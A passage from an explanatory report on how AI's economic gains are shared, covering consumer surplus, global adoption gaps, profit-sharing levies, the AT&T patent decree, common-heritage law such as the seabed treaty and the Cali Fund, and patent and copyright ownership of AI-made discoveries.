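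AI companies received far less than this from consumers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of it, the companies would have received only about 11 percent of that year's combined surplus and revenue, and their profit would have been smaller still. Collis made a similar comparison for 2024, using $97 billion of surplus and about $7 billion of American revenue, and concluded that about 93 percent of the gains went to consumers.

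These comparisons support the economists' view, but they leave out business customers, who provide much of the industry's income. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took in more in the third quarter of 2026 than the $14.2 billion estimated for the whole consumer market in 2025. Nobody has a good estimate of what businesses gain from AI beyond what they pay, so the industry's overall capture rate is unknown.

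The average also hides large differences between users. In March 2026, half said they would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent turned down even $500. The researchers capped each valuation at $500, which makes their total too low if those people meant what they said. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may ask for more than they would accept in a real deal.

Asking people one at a time creates another problem. A student might want $200 to give up AI for a month because her classmates would still have it, but she might mind much less if the whole class lost access. Adding up everyone's answers then overstates what the class gains from having AI.

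The surveys include only people living in the United States, and they can't measure harm to people who don't use the tools or benefits from discoveries that reach people in other ways. They would record how much a translator values her chatbot, but not that she had lost her livelihood to AI. They would also miss a patient whose new drug came from an AI model.

### Who uses AI?

Nordhaus's estimate shows how the gains are split between developers and everyone else, but not how they are distributed among everyone else. That distribution matters more for the Central Claim. Microsoft publishes the widest data on it, estimating the share of working-age people in each country who have used a generative AI product. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) bases these estimates on anonymised records of activity on the company's own software, adjusted for differences between countries in devices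 and Internet access.

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI, according to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese news outlet IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The rate was about 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64 percent in Singapore, but 33 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st. A country therefore does not need to be home to the leading AI companies to use AI heavily.

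Rich countries as a group are well ahead of poor ones, which Microsoft calls the Global North and the Global South:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

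Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes the gap in AI use between the global North and South as widening. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, so use has grown at nearly the same rate in both groups. At the past year's pace, the South would reach the North's present level in about four years. These comparisons are rough because the periods differ in length. Someone who tried a chatbot once also counts the same as someone who uses one all day.

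Countries differ much more in how much people use the models of one company, Anthropic. It reported that in 2025 people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, while the figure for Nigeria was 0.2, a 23-fold difference per person. Anthropic also reported that India ranks second in total use of Claude but 101st in use per person.

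Anthropic also found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tends to have 0.7 percent higher use of Claude. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would use Claude about five times as much, so use would be less unequal than income. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that the pattern does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income alone is therefore a poor guide to what limits use in those countries.

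Language is another obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and Internet access. Microsoft also estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an Internet connection or a computer. Some of them may still benefit indirectly, so figures on use may understate how far the gains reach.

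### Could poorer countries end up worse off?

Korinek and Stiglitz, the economists whose warning Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could undo much of what poorer countries have gained from trade. Over the past half century, many of these countries grew richer by selling the world their abundant cheap labour and natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to reduce the need for both, and so to lower what other countries will pay for them. They also expect a few firms, mostly in rich countries, to win most of the market for AI itself.

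Suppose a country's call centres earn $10 billion a year from foreign companies, and an AI system can then do the same work for $2 billion. The foreign companies save $8 billion. If the call centre workers find other jobs that bring in $6 billion, their country is $4 billion poorer. The world gains $4 billion overall, and a study of the capture rate would correctly find that customers got most of the benefit, even though the workers lost income.

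Indian software workers show why it is hard to predict who will lose. Anthropic classified 45.2 percent of the tasks Indians give Claude as software work, the highest share of any country, and estimated that users finish in about 15 minutes what would otherwise take 3.8 hours. A programmer in Bengaluru could earn more by using the saved time to take on extra projects. But if her foreign clients can work as fast with the same model, they may pay her less or do the work themselves.

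AI could also give poorer countries services they have never had enough of, such as specialist medical advice. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that these countries adapt cheap AI tools to local languages and needs instead of trying to build frontier models. Villagers who get a diagnosis they could not get before have gained something even if the national economy loses exports. Korinek and Stiglitz's forecast is therefore far from certain, but it gives reason to doubt that low prices will eventually make everybody better off.

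### Are there any profits to share yet?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $567 million, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its capture rate that quarter was below zero, and investors in effect paid part of the cost of serving its customers.

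A tax on profits would have raised nothing from that quarter. A 1 percent tax on revenue would have raised $170 million, or about two cents for each person on Earth, and it would have increased the loss.

The effect on the wider economy has also been modest so far. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". A small effect on GDP is consistent with the large consumer surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because GDP mostly leaves out the value of things people get free or cheaply.

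Anthropic's investors are betting on much larger profits later. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. There will be a great deal to share if those profits arrive, but investors will bear much of the loss if they don't.

Huang, who works at Anthropic, and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that waiting is dangerous, because the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid being taxed by the time sharing becomes necessary. Their worry is a reason to agree on rules early, even if no money changes hands for years. But investors can take early rules into account when they decide whether to invest.

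### How much must a developer expect to keep?

Suppose a research project costs $10 billion and has a 20 percent chance of success, and success would be worth $100 billion to society. The expected value to society is $20 billion, so the project is worth doing. If the developer keeps a share *s* of the value, its expected income is *s* × $20 billion, so it must keep at least half to break even.

In general, for a project that costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *V*, the developer needs

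*s* ≥ *C* / (*pV*).

With the same cost and the same prize, the threshold falls quickly as success becomes more likely:

| Chance of success | Expected value to society | Smallest share the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 100% |
| 20% | $20 billion | 50% |
| 40% | $40 billion | 25% |
| 80% | $80 billion | 12.5% |

Delay raises the threshold further. If investors want a 10 percent annual return and must wait five years, the threshold for the project with a 20 percent chance of success rises from 50 percent to about 80 percent. A rule that takes half the value of every successful project would therefore stop the risky and slow projects first, and these may include the most important research.

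A low capture rate also discourages investment. By the same formula, a developer that expected to keep only 3 percent of the gain would not start the project unless success was worth about $1.7 trillion, while society would want it to go ahead for anything above $50 billion. Developers would therefore turn down projects between those two figures even though the public would benefit from them. People cite Nordhaus's low capture rate to show that the public already gets nearly everything, but it is also a reason to think that private firms do too little research and that governments should pay for more of it.

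#### A levy on the largest profits

Most proposals for sharing AI's profits would leave ordinary profits alone. Under a windfall clause, for example, a company promises in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Such a promise could still discourage investment, even though a company that rich would remain rich after giving. Investors decide before they know which projects will succeed, and they may be counting on an enormous success to cover their losses on the failures.

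Suppose a project has an 80 percent chance of earning nothing, a 15 percent chance of earning its developer $40 billion and a 5 percent chance of earning it $400 billion. The developer's expected income is $26 billion, of which $20 billion comes from the $400 billion outcome. Now suppose the government takes 90 percent of any income above $100 billion. The developer would keep $130 billion of the $400 billion, and its expected income would fall to $12.5 billion.

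If the project costs $10 billion, the developer still goes ahead. If it costs $15 billion, the levy stops it, even though the developer would have paid only in the one case in twenty where it became very rich. A 50 percent levy on the same income would leave an expected $18.5 billion, enough for either project. Whether a levy on the largest profits deters investment therefore depends on how far the expected income exceeded the cost before the levy, which outsiders usually don't know.

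The government can reduce the damage by sharing losses too. Suppose the developer of the first project, which costs $10 billion and has a 20 percent chance of success, would keep $60 billion if it succeeded. Without a tax, the developer's expected profit is $2 billion. A tax that takes half of the $50 billion profit from a success and ignores failures turns this into an expected loss of $3 billion. If the government also refunds half of the cost when the project fails, the developer expects to make $1 billion and goes ahead. But the public then pays for half of every failure, which is a lot to ask of taxpayers when many of the projects are bad.

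#### When more investment is wasteful

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. In AI, several companies often pursue the same thing, and the first to succeed may be only a few months ahead of the next. Suppose any number of labs can each spend $10 billion on the $100 billion project, each with an independent 20 percent chance of success, and that one of the successful labs, chosen at random, takes the whole prize.

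The first lab adds $20 billion of expected value. A second raises the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 20 to 36 percent, which adds $16 billion. A third adds $12.8 billion and a fourth about $10.2 billion, but a fifth would add only $8.2 billion, less than the lab costs, so four labs are best for society. But if the winner keeps the whole prize, a fifth through eighth lab can also expect to make money, mostly by winning a prize that another lab would otherwise have won. If the winner keeps only 70 percent, exactly four labs enter.

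In a race like this, sharing some of the prize would save money without giving up any research worth its cost. Taking too much would still do harm, because at 60 percent only two labs would enter. The real numbers for frontier AI are unknown, but the example shows that a fall in investment does not by itself mean the public has lost.

### What happened when AT&T had to share

Governments have occasionally forced a company to give away its inventions, so economists can check what happened next. In the 1950s, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran nearly all long-distance telephone lines in the United States. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. The government sued to break up AT&T in 1949, alleging among other things that the company refused to license its patents to competitors. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for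 military research, lobbied against a break-up.

The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents royalty-free, about 1.3 percent of all patents in force in the country. It could still charge reasonable fees for later patents. The decree also barred it from entering any business other than telecommunications, although more than half of the patents were mainly useful in other industries.

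*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how much other companies then built on AT&T's inventions by counting patent citations. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those are free to use. The study matched 4,533 of AT&T's patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and field of technology that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups about equally often. From 1955, when word of the settlement was already spreading, they cited AT&T's patents more, and the difference lasted until about 1960, when a typical one of those patents expired.

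Citations rose by 17 percent, from about 0.115 to 0.135 per patent per year. Across all 7,820 patents, that makes nearly 1,000 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues put the value of the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion, assuming none of them would have existed otherwise. Young, small firms and individual inventors accounted for most of the change. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else.

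Watzinger and colleagues tested whether some other event in 1955 had made these technologies more popular. They looked at four companies that gained nothing from the decree because they already had agreements to share patents with AT&T. These companies' citations did not increase, so the free licences are a much better explanation.

Being forced to share its patents did not noticeably slow AT&T down. The company built on its old patents a little less often, but the drop was less than a third of the increase among other companies. It kept spending about the same fraction of its revenue on research and moved more of that work into telecommunications.

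We can't assume an AI company would do the same, because AT&T was a regulated monopoly. *The Private Capture of Public Genius* (Armstrong 2026) describes how regulators let AT&T charge telephone customers for its research costs and earn a return of about 7 percent on the equipment it installed. No AI developer has that guarantee. The decree also required free licensing only for inventions AT&T had already made, so the company could still hope to profit from new ones. A government could copy the decree by opening up existing AI discoveries and promising to leave future ones alone, provided developers believed the promise. The AT&T case provides little evidence about the effects of a permanent duty to give everything away.

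The decree also did little for those it was supposed to help. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on inventions in telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use the patents for free and still have no one to sell to. An AI developer that had to publish its discoveries could similarly keep rivals out if it controlled the computing power or the customers they needed. The people who gained from the decree were mostly inventors in other industries who already had the skills and equipment to use what AT&T knew. Giving researchers free access to AI models might help the same sort of people, but it would do much less for a family without electricity.

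## Has the law ever treated anything as belonging to all of humanity?

The AT&T decree opened up one company's patents, and it worked because an American court could enforce it. A claim held by everyone on Earth would need international law to support it. A few treaties and declarations have treated something as belonging to all of humankind, so we can check what people got from them.

### Things common to all in Roman law

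Roman lawyers held that some things belong to everyone by nature. The *Institutes*, a legal textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, lists the air, running water, the sea and therefore the seashore. Anyone could walk on the shore as long as they left the houses there alone. Lawyers still call such a thing *res communis*.

This rule gave people access to the sea, but no share of what others took from it. Wild fish belonged to nobody until someone caught them, so a fisherman kept his whole catch and a farmer inland had no claim on it. An AI developer could readily accept the same rule. Published science is open to everyone, much as the sea was, and the developer could claim the model it trained on that science just as the fisherman claimed his catch.

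### The common heritage of humankind

The common heritage of humankind is a principle of international law that treats humanity more like a joint owner. Lawyers usually give it five elements:

- No state, company or person may appropriate the area or resource.
- An international body manages it on everyone's behalf.
- All countries share the benefits of using it.
- People may use it only for peaceful purposes.
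- Each generation must preserve it for the next.

In 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed be treated as the common heritage of mankind. Lumps of rock there, called polymetallic nodules, contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Pardo estimated that an international agency could be taking in about $6 billion a year from the seabed by 1975. In 1970, 108 states voted for a General Assembly declaration of the principle.

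### The deep seabed

The principle became binding law in 1994, when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states had agreed in 1982, took effect. The principle applies to the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the treaty calls the Area. Under Article 137, all rights to the Area's resources are "vested in mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, all states may use it for peaceful purposes, and they must share the financial benefits equitably. A company can still own the minerals it brings up, but it needs a contract with the Authority first.

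The 1982 version offered poorer countries mining sites and technology as well as money. A company that wanted a mining site had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining business. The company might also have to sell its mining technology to either on fair commercial terms, and member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join on these terms.

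In 1994 a second agreement dropped the compulsory technology sales and the duty to finance the first mine, but kept the reserved sites and the sharing of revenue. Developing countries thus kept their claim to income from mining but gave up much of their claim to the ability to mine. Where the two texts conflict, the 1994 agreement prevails (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Most industrial countries then joined. The Authority now has 172 members, but the United States is still not among them.

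So far there has been no income to share. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, reports that no commercial mining contract has been approved. In July 2026 the Authority's members were still negotiating the rules for mining, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause because so little is known about the damage mining would do. The rules for dividing the money are at an even earlier stage, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, a trade press article. The Authority's staff have written a concept note for a Common Heritage Fund that could one day pay out the money.

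In the meantime, the Authority has a budget of $26.4 million for 2025 and 2026, and it expects fees from exploration companies to supply only about 18 percent of its revenue. Developing countries get some smaller benefits, such as training and help with marine research. Five governments gave about $110,000 to the Authority's fund for these purposes in the year to March 2026.

The duty to share is probably not the main reason nobody has mined, since mining several kilometres under water is difficult and much of the opposition is environmental. But the unfinished rules have had some effect. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many exploration companies are spending well below their plans and blame the lack of mining regulations. In 2025 the American arm of The Metals Company, one of these companies, announced that it would apply for a permit under United States law instead. The Authority's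 head, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law, but the United States never accepted the treaty that gives the Authority its powers.

### The Moon and the human genome

The Moon Agreement of 1979 applied the principle to the Moon and its natural resources. Its parties promised to set up an international system to manage those resources when mining was about to become feasible. The system would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

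Fewer than twenty states joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, leaving 17. The main space powers rely on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibits claims of sovereignty but does not specify who owns material extracted in space. A 2015 American law lets US citizens keep and sell what they extract there. The Moon Agreement has therefore distributed nothing, and it has little influence over the countries most likely to mine the Moon.

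The human genome received a much weaker status. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, declared in 1997 that the genome is the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". Under Article 4 of the declaration, the genome "in its natural state" shall not give rise to financial gains. The declaration is not a treaty, and it created no fund or management body.

The words "natural state" leave companies free to profit from what they make with genetic knowledge, such as tests and drugs. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in a 2013 case about Myriad Genetics, ruling that nobody can patent a human gene just by isolating it, but that a company may patent certain DNA it has made in the laboratory. People everywhere can read the genome today mainly because the publicly funded Human Genome Project put its results online as it produced them. It had begun doing so before UNESCO adopted the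 declaration.

### Genetic data from around the world

Two newer schemes deal with something much more like AI training data. They cover computer records of the genes of plants, animals and microbes, which treaty negotiators call digital sequence information. Anyone can download these records from public databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops. Like the text that AI developers collect, the records come from all over the world and cost almost nothing to copy, and a product rarely comes from just one of them.

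#### The high seas treaty

States adopted the high seas treaty in 2023, and it took effect in January 2026 for the countries that have joined. It covers genetic material and genetic data from waters beyond national jurisdiction. Developing countries wanted the common heritage principle to govern these resources, while several industrial countries preferred the freedom of the high seas, which is close to the Roman rule. The treaty lists both the common heritage principle and the freedom of scientific research among its guiding principles.

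The treaty sets no rate for companies. The member states must decide later how users will pay, and their options include a percentage of sales, payments when a product reaches certain milestones, and a tiered fee. Until they do, each developed country must also pay into a special fund half as much as it contributes to the treaty's budget. These payments can't begin until the member states adopt a budget at their first conference, which they must hold by January 2027.

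#### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund, named after the Colombian city where countries agreed on it in 2024, asks companies to pay directly. Under a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting nature, companies that benefit commercially from genetic data "should" give the fund 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. These rates are only indicative, and they apply to companies that exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

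The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, about twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firm Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085 and the British firm TierraViva AI gave $1,000. Two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them.

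Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Another policy adviser knew of no country with a law to encourage payments, or even a plan for one. Companies also fear that they will pay the fund and then have to pay again under national law. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing rules and rests on a misunderstanding of how researchers use genetic data to find medicines. Some of these complaints may be sincere, but companies have little reason to help improve the scheme when they can download all the data without paying.

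Countries discussed the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They approved all the major texts, but the fund was still "nearly empty", according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the same indicative rates and set up a working group to develop the scheme further. It would allow payouts before the next conference, in 2028, only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

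The draft also includes a formula that would give half the money to indigenous peoples and local communities, and half to developing countries and countries moving to market economies. Within the countries' half, 70 percent would depend on an index of each country's biodiversity, 20 percent would be split equally and 10 percent would favour countries with lower incomes. Most of the money would thus reward people who look after the source of the data. A city dweller in Norway would get nothing, so even a full Cali Fund would not benefit every person.

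### Would a frontier model qualify?

The first element, the ban on appropriation, fits a frontier model badly. Nobody had made or owned the deep seabed when states declared it common heritage. But a frontier model is made by a company at great expense, and the company already owns the copies on its servers. A government that declared the model common property would be taking it from the company, and in many countries the government would have to pay compensation.

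The seabed rules let companies own the nickel they bring up, in return for a payment. Someone could treat the world's published knowledge as the seabed and an AI model as the nickel. The developer would then own the model but owe a share of what it earned. The comparison is imperfect, because mining nickel leaves less for others, while training a model uses up no knowledge.

AI would be harder to manage internationally because data centres stand on national soil, and an international body could not run them without the host government's consent. The international seabed and the Moon lie outside every country, so no government had to give up territory to let others manage them. The United States, home to several leading AI companies, has joined neither the Law of the Sea Convention nor the Moon Agreement.

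However, states have occasionally agreed to share income from resources they control. Under Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay part of their value to the Seabed Authority, which passes it on to the member states. The payment starts at 1 percent in the sixth year of production and rises to 7 percent in the twelfth. Canada's Bay du Nord oil field may be the first to owe it, but it is not yet producing. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement while leaving servers under national control.

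Sharing the benefits is the easiest element to apply to a company, though the amounts could be small. Anthropic would have owed $17 million for the third quarter of 2026 at the Cali Fund's revenue rate, or about a fifth of a cent for each person on Earth, and nothing at the fund's profit rate.

Governments would probably resist the peaceful-purposes rule most strongly. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A state that expects AI to determine who wins future wars is unlikely to put its best models under the authority of a body that prohibits military use.

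The duty to future generations makes the most sense for things that people can use up or ruin. Model weights don't wear out, and a better model usually replaces them within about a year. The supply of new human writing is more fragile, because authors may stop publishing if they lose readers or income to AI. That is a reason to protect the people who produce training data, even if nobody treats the models as heritage.

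### Proposals to make AI common heritage

*Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind* (Wye and Su, 2023) proposes applying the common heritage principle to AI's basic components. It suggests freeing certain AI technologies from intellectual property protection so that more people can experiment and build new applications, and discusses open access and open data licences as ways to do this.

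This would widen access, but it is closer to the Roman rule than to the seabed treaty. Anyone could use the components, but those with the most chips could do the most with them. As with AT&T's patents, most of the gains would go to people who already had the skills and equipment to use them.

In 1983, members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization agreed in an undertaking that plant genetic resources, including seeds, were "a heritage of mankind" and should be available without restriction. Many developing countries came to see this as a bad deal, because foreign companies could collect their farmers' seeds for free and sell back improved varieties that the companies owned. In 1992, states agreed the Convention on Biological Diversity, which instead recognised each country's sovereign rights over its genetic resources.

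Writers could face the same problem if states declared training data to be common heritage. A novelist in Kenya who can now demand a licence fee might lose that right, while the company that trained on her books kept its revenue. She would be better off only if the declaration came with a mandatory payment from the company, and the Cali Fund cannot compel companies to pay.

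## Who legally owns a discovery made by an AI model?

Who owns a discovery made by an AI model depends on national patent and copyright law and on the contracts between AI companies and their customers, since no treaty makes such discoveries the common heritage of humankind. Patent and copyright law are both based on the assumption that a human did the creative work. If a model did it instead, the discovery may have no legal owner.

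### Can a machine be an inventor?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. Companies own most patents, but they get the rights from human inventors, normally through employment contracts.

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the only inventor, and claimed the patents for himself, arguing that he was entitled to them because he owned the machine.

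In the United States, the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, ruled against Thaler in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) explains that a "person" in law can be a corporation, so the court read "individual" more narrowly, as a human being. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2022), the judges found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress meant anything else. Because the ruling interprets a word in a statute, Congress could change the result by amending the Act.

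The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Thaler's appeal in December 2023. In Britain, someone who is not the inventor can apply for a patent only if the inventor's right has passed to them. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that this is impossible if there was no human inventor. Thaler argued that the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns her calf. The court replied that this rule covers physical property, not ideas.

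Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, stressed that the court was not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines *should* be patentable, as NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) reports. He added that the case might have gone differently if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS a sophisticated tool. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application much like that, which named Thaler as the inventor and mentioned that he had prompted DABUS. The rule against machine inventors may therefore block few patents, because most applicants are willing to name themselves as inventors.

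### How much must a person contribute?

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued its current rules, the *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, in November 2025. Examiners must reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. They treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and apply the same inventorship test as for any other invention.

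That test is conception, which means forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan", and be able to describe it precisely enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research. When several people work on an invention, each must also make a significant contribution to count as a joint inventor.

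The guidance replaced rules from February 2024, which had applied the test for joint inventors even to one person working with an AI system. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions interpret the same court decisions. They think the law has not changed, but that the office now wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

The hard case is when a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein and receives a complete chemical structure. She started with only a goal, and the answer gave her a definite idea that she can describe precisely but didn't work out herself.

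The USPTO's position partly supports each side. It accepts that AI may "generate ideas", and it cites a nineteenth-century ruling that Samuel Morse could be the inventor of his telegraph even though he had learned from books and other scientists. But Morse put the pieces together himself. If a colleague had told him the whole design, the colleague would have been the inventor. A chemist who copies a structure from a model is more like someone who was told the whole design, except that no other human can claim to have invented it. According to AI Law Wiki's *Thaler v. Vidal*, the case did not resolve how much human involvement is enough.

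The chemist may never have to answer this question, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The question is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor tries to have a valuable patent cancelled and its lawyers ask to see the chemist's conversations with the model.

### Copyright

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the words of an article, but not the idea itself. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing one of his AI systems as its author, but in 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him because American copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

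A person who uses AI can still own copyright in what she adds, such as her rewording of a model's draft or her arrangement of its pictures in a book. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that, with current tools, writing a prompt doesn't by itself give the user copyright in the output, because she doesn't control how the model carries it out.

Copyright matters more for novels and pictures than for science. Copyright in a paper about a new molecule would stop other people from reprinting the paper, but not from making the molecule.

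### Theorems and laws of nature

Nobody can patent a theorem or a law of nature, whether a person or a machine discovered it. The US Supreme Court has held that laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas are not patentable, and gave Einstein's E = mc² as an example. European patent law also excludes scientific theories and mathematical methods as such.

The main reason is that such a patent would cover too much. In 1972 the court rejected a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the method had no real use except on computers and a patent would in effect have covered the mathematics itself. The owner could have charged everyone who needed the calculation, including people working on problems the inventor had never thought of.

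People can patent a particular use of a mathematical result. In 1981 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a process for moulding rubber that used a well-known equation to work out when to open the mould. Other people could still use the equation for anything else. Similarly, if a model proves a theorem about how waves focus, an engineer could patent an ultrasound scanner that relies on it, but not the theorem.

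Anyone is free to use a theorem once it is published. Most people cannot do much with one directly, so whatever they gain will come from products that somebody may own.

### What the AI companies' contracts say

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, give the user ownership of the output and transfer all of OpenAI's rights in it, "if any", to the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly transfer Anthropic's rights, "if any", provided the user has complied with the terms. Business customers of both companies also own their output, according to OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms, which ConductAtlas quotes.

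The words "if any" mean that the customer gets only whatever rights OpenAI has, just as someone can sign over his interest in a house without promising that he has one. If a molecule discovered by a model has no human inventor, OpenAI has no patent right to pass on. The contract still stops OpenAI from claiming the molecule, but it doesn't let the customer stop others from making it.

OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, and the rights it transfers to one user do not cover another user's output. Two drug companies could ask the same question, get the same molecule and each own their output under OpenAI's terms.

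Both companies forbid customers to use their services to build competing AI models. They may also train future models on individual users' conversations unless the user opts out, and Anthropic may do so in some cases even then. Under its commercial terms and its terms for schools, Anthropic promises not to train on customers' content. A laboratory that needs to keep its work secret would therefore be unwise to use a consumer account.

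### Have AI companies asked for a share?

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the company might one day earn money from its customers' discoveries. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". The Information reported that at a panel in Davos she gave the example of taking a "license to the drug that is discovered".

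Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this. He said the company was not making such deals, and that any future deal would be a special agreement with a large organisation and would not affect individual users.

In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a possible deal in which OpenAI would pay for a drug company's use of its models and then "get some royalty" (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026)). He said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. According to UNN, he said AI-driven science would need so much capital that OpenAI might sometimes act as an investor. The next day, Albergotti (2026) predicted in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal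 won't work* that the plan would fail.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a royalty deal since then. It formed a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk in April. The Daily Upside recalled Friar's idea in its article on the partnership, *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*, but neither company responded to its request for comment. OpenAI lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request, but that is a fee for work done, not a share of a discovery.

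OpenAI now sells GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug research, at published prices of $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $25 per million of output, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026). A customer whose search for a drug took 100 million tokens of output would pay $2,500 for that output, whether the search failed or led to a best-selling medicine. A 1 percent royalty on a drug with annual sales of $1 billion would bring in $10 million a year. OpenAI would understandably like the royalty, while a customer that could afford the fee would rather pay that. A royalty would appeal more to customers whose research needed far more computing power than they could buy.

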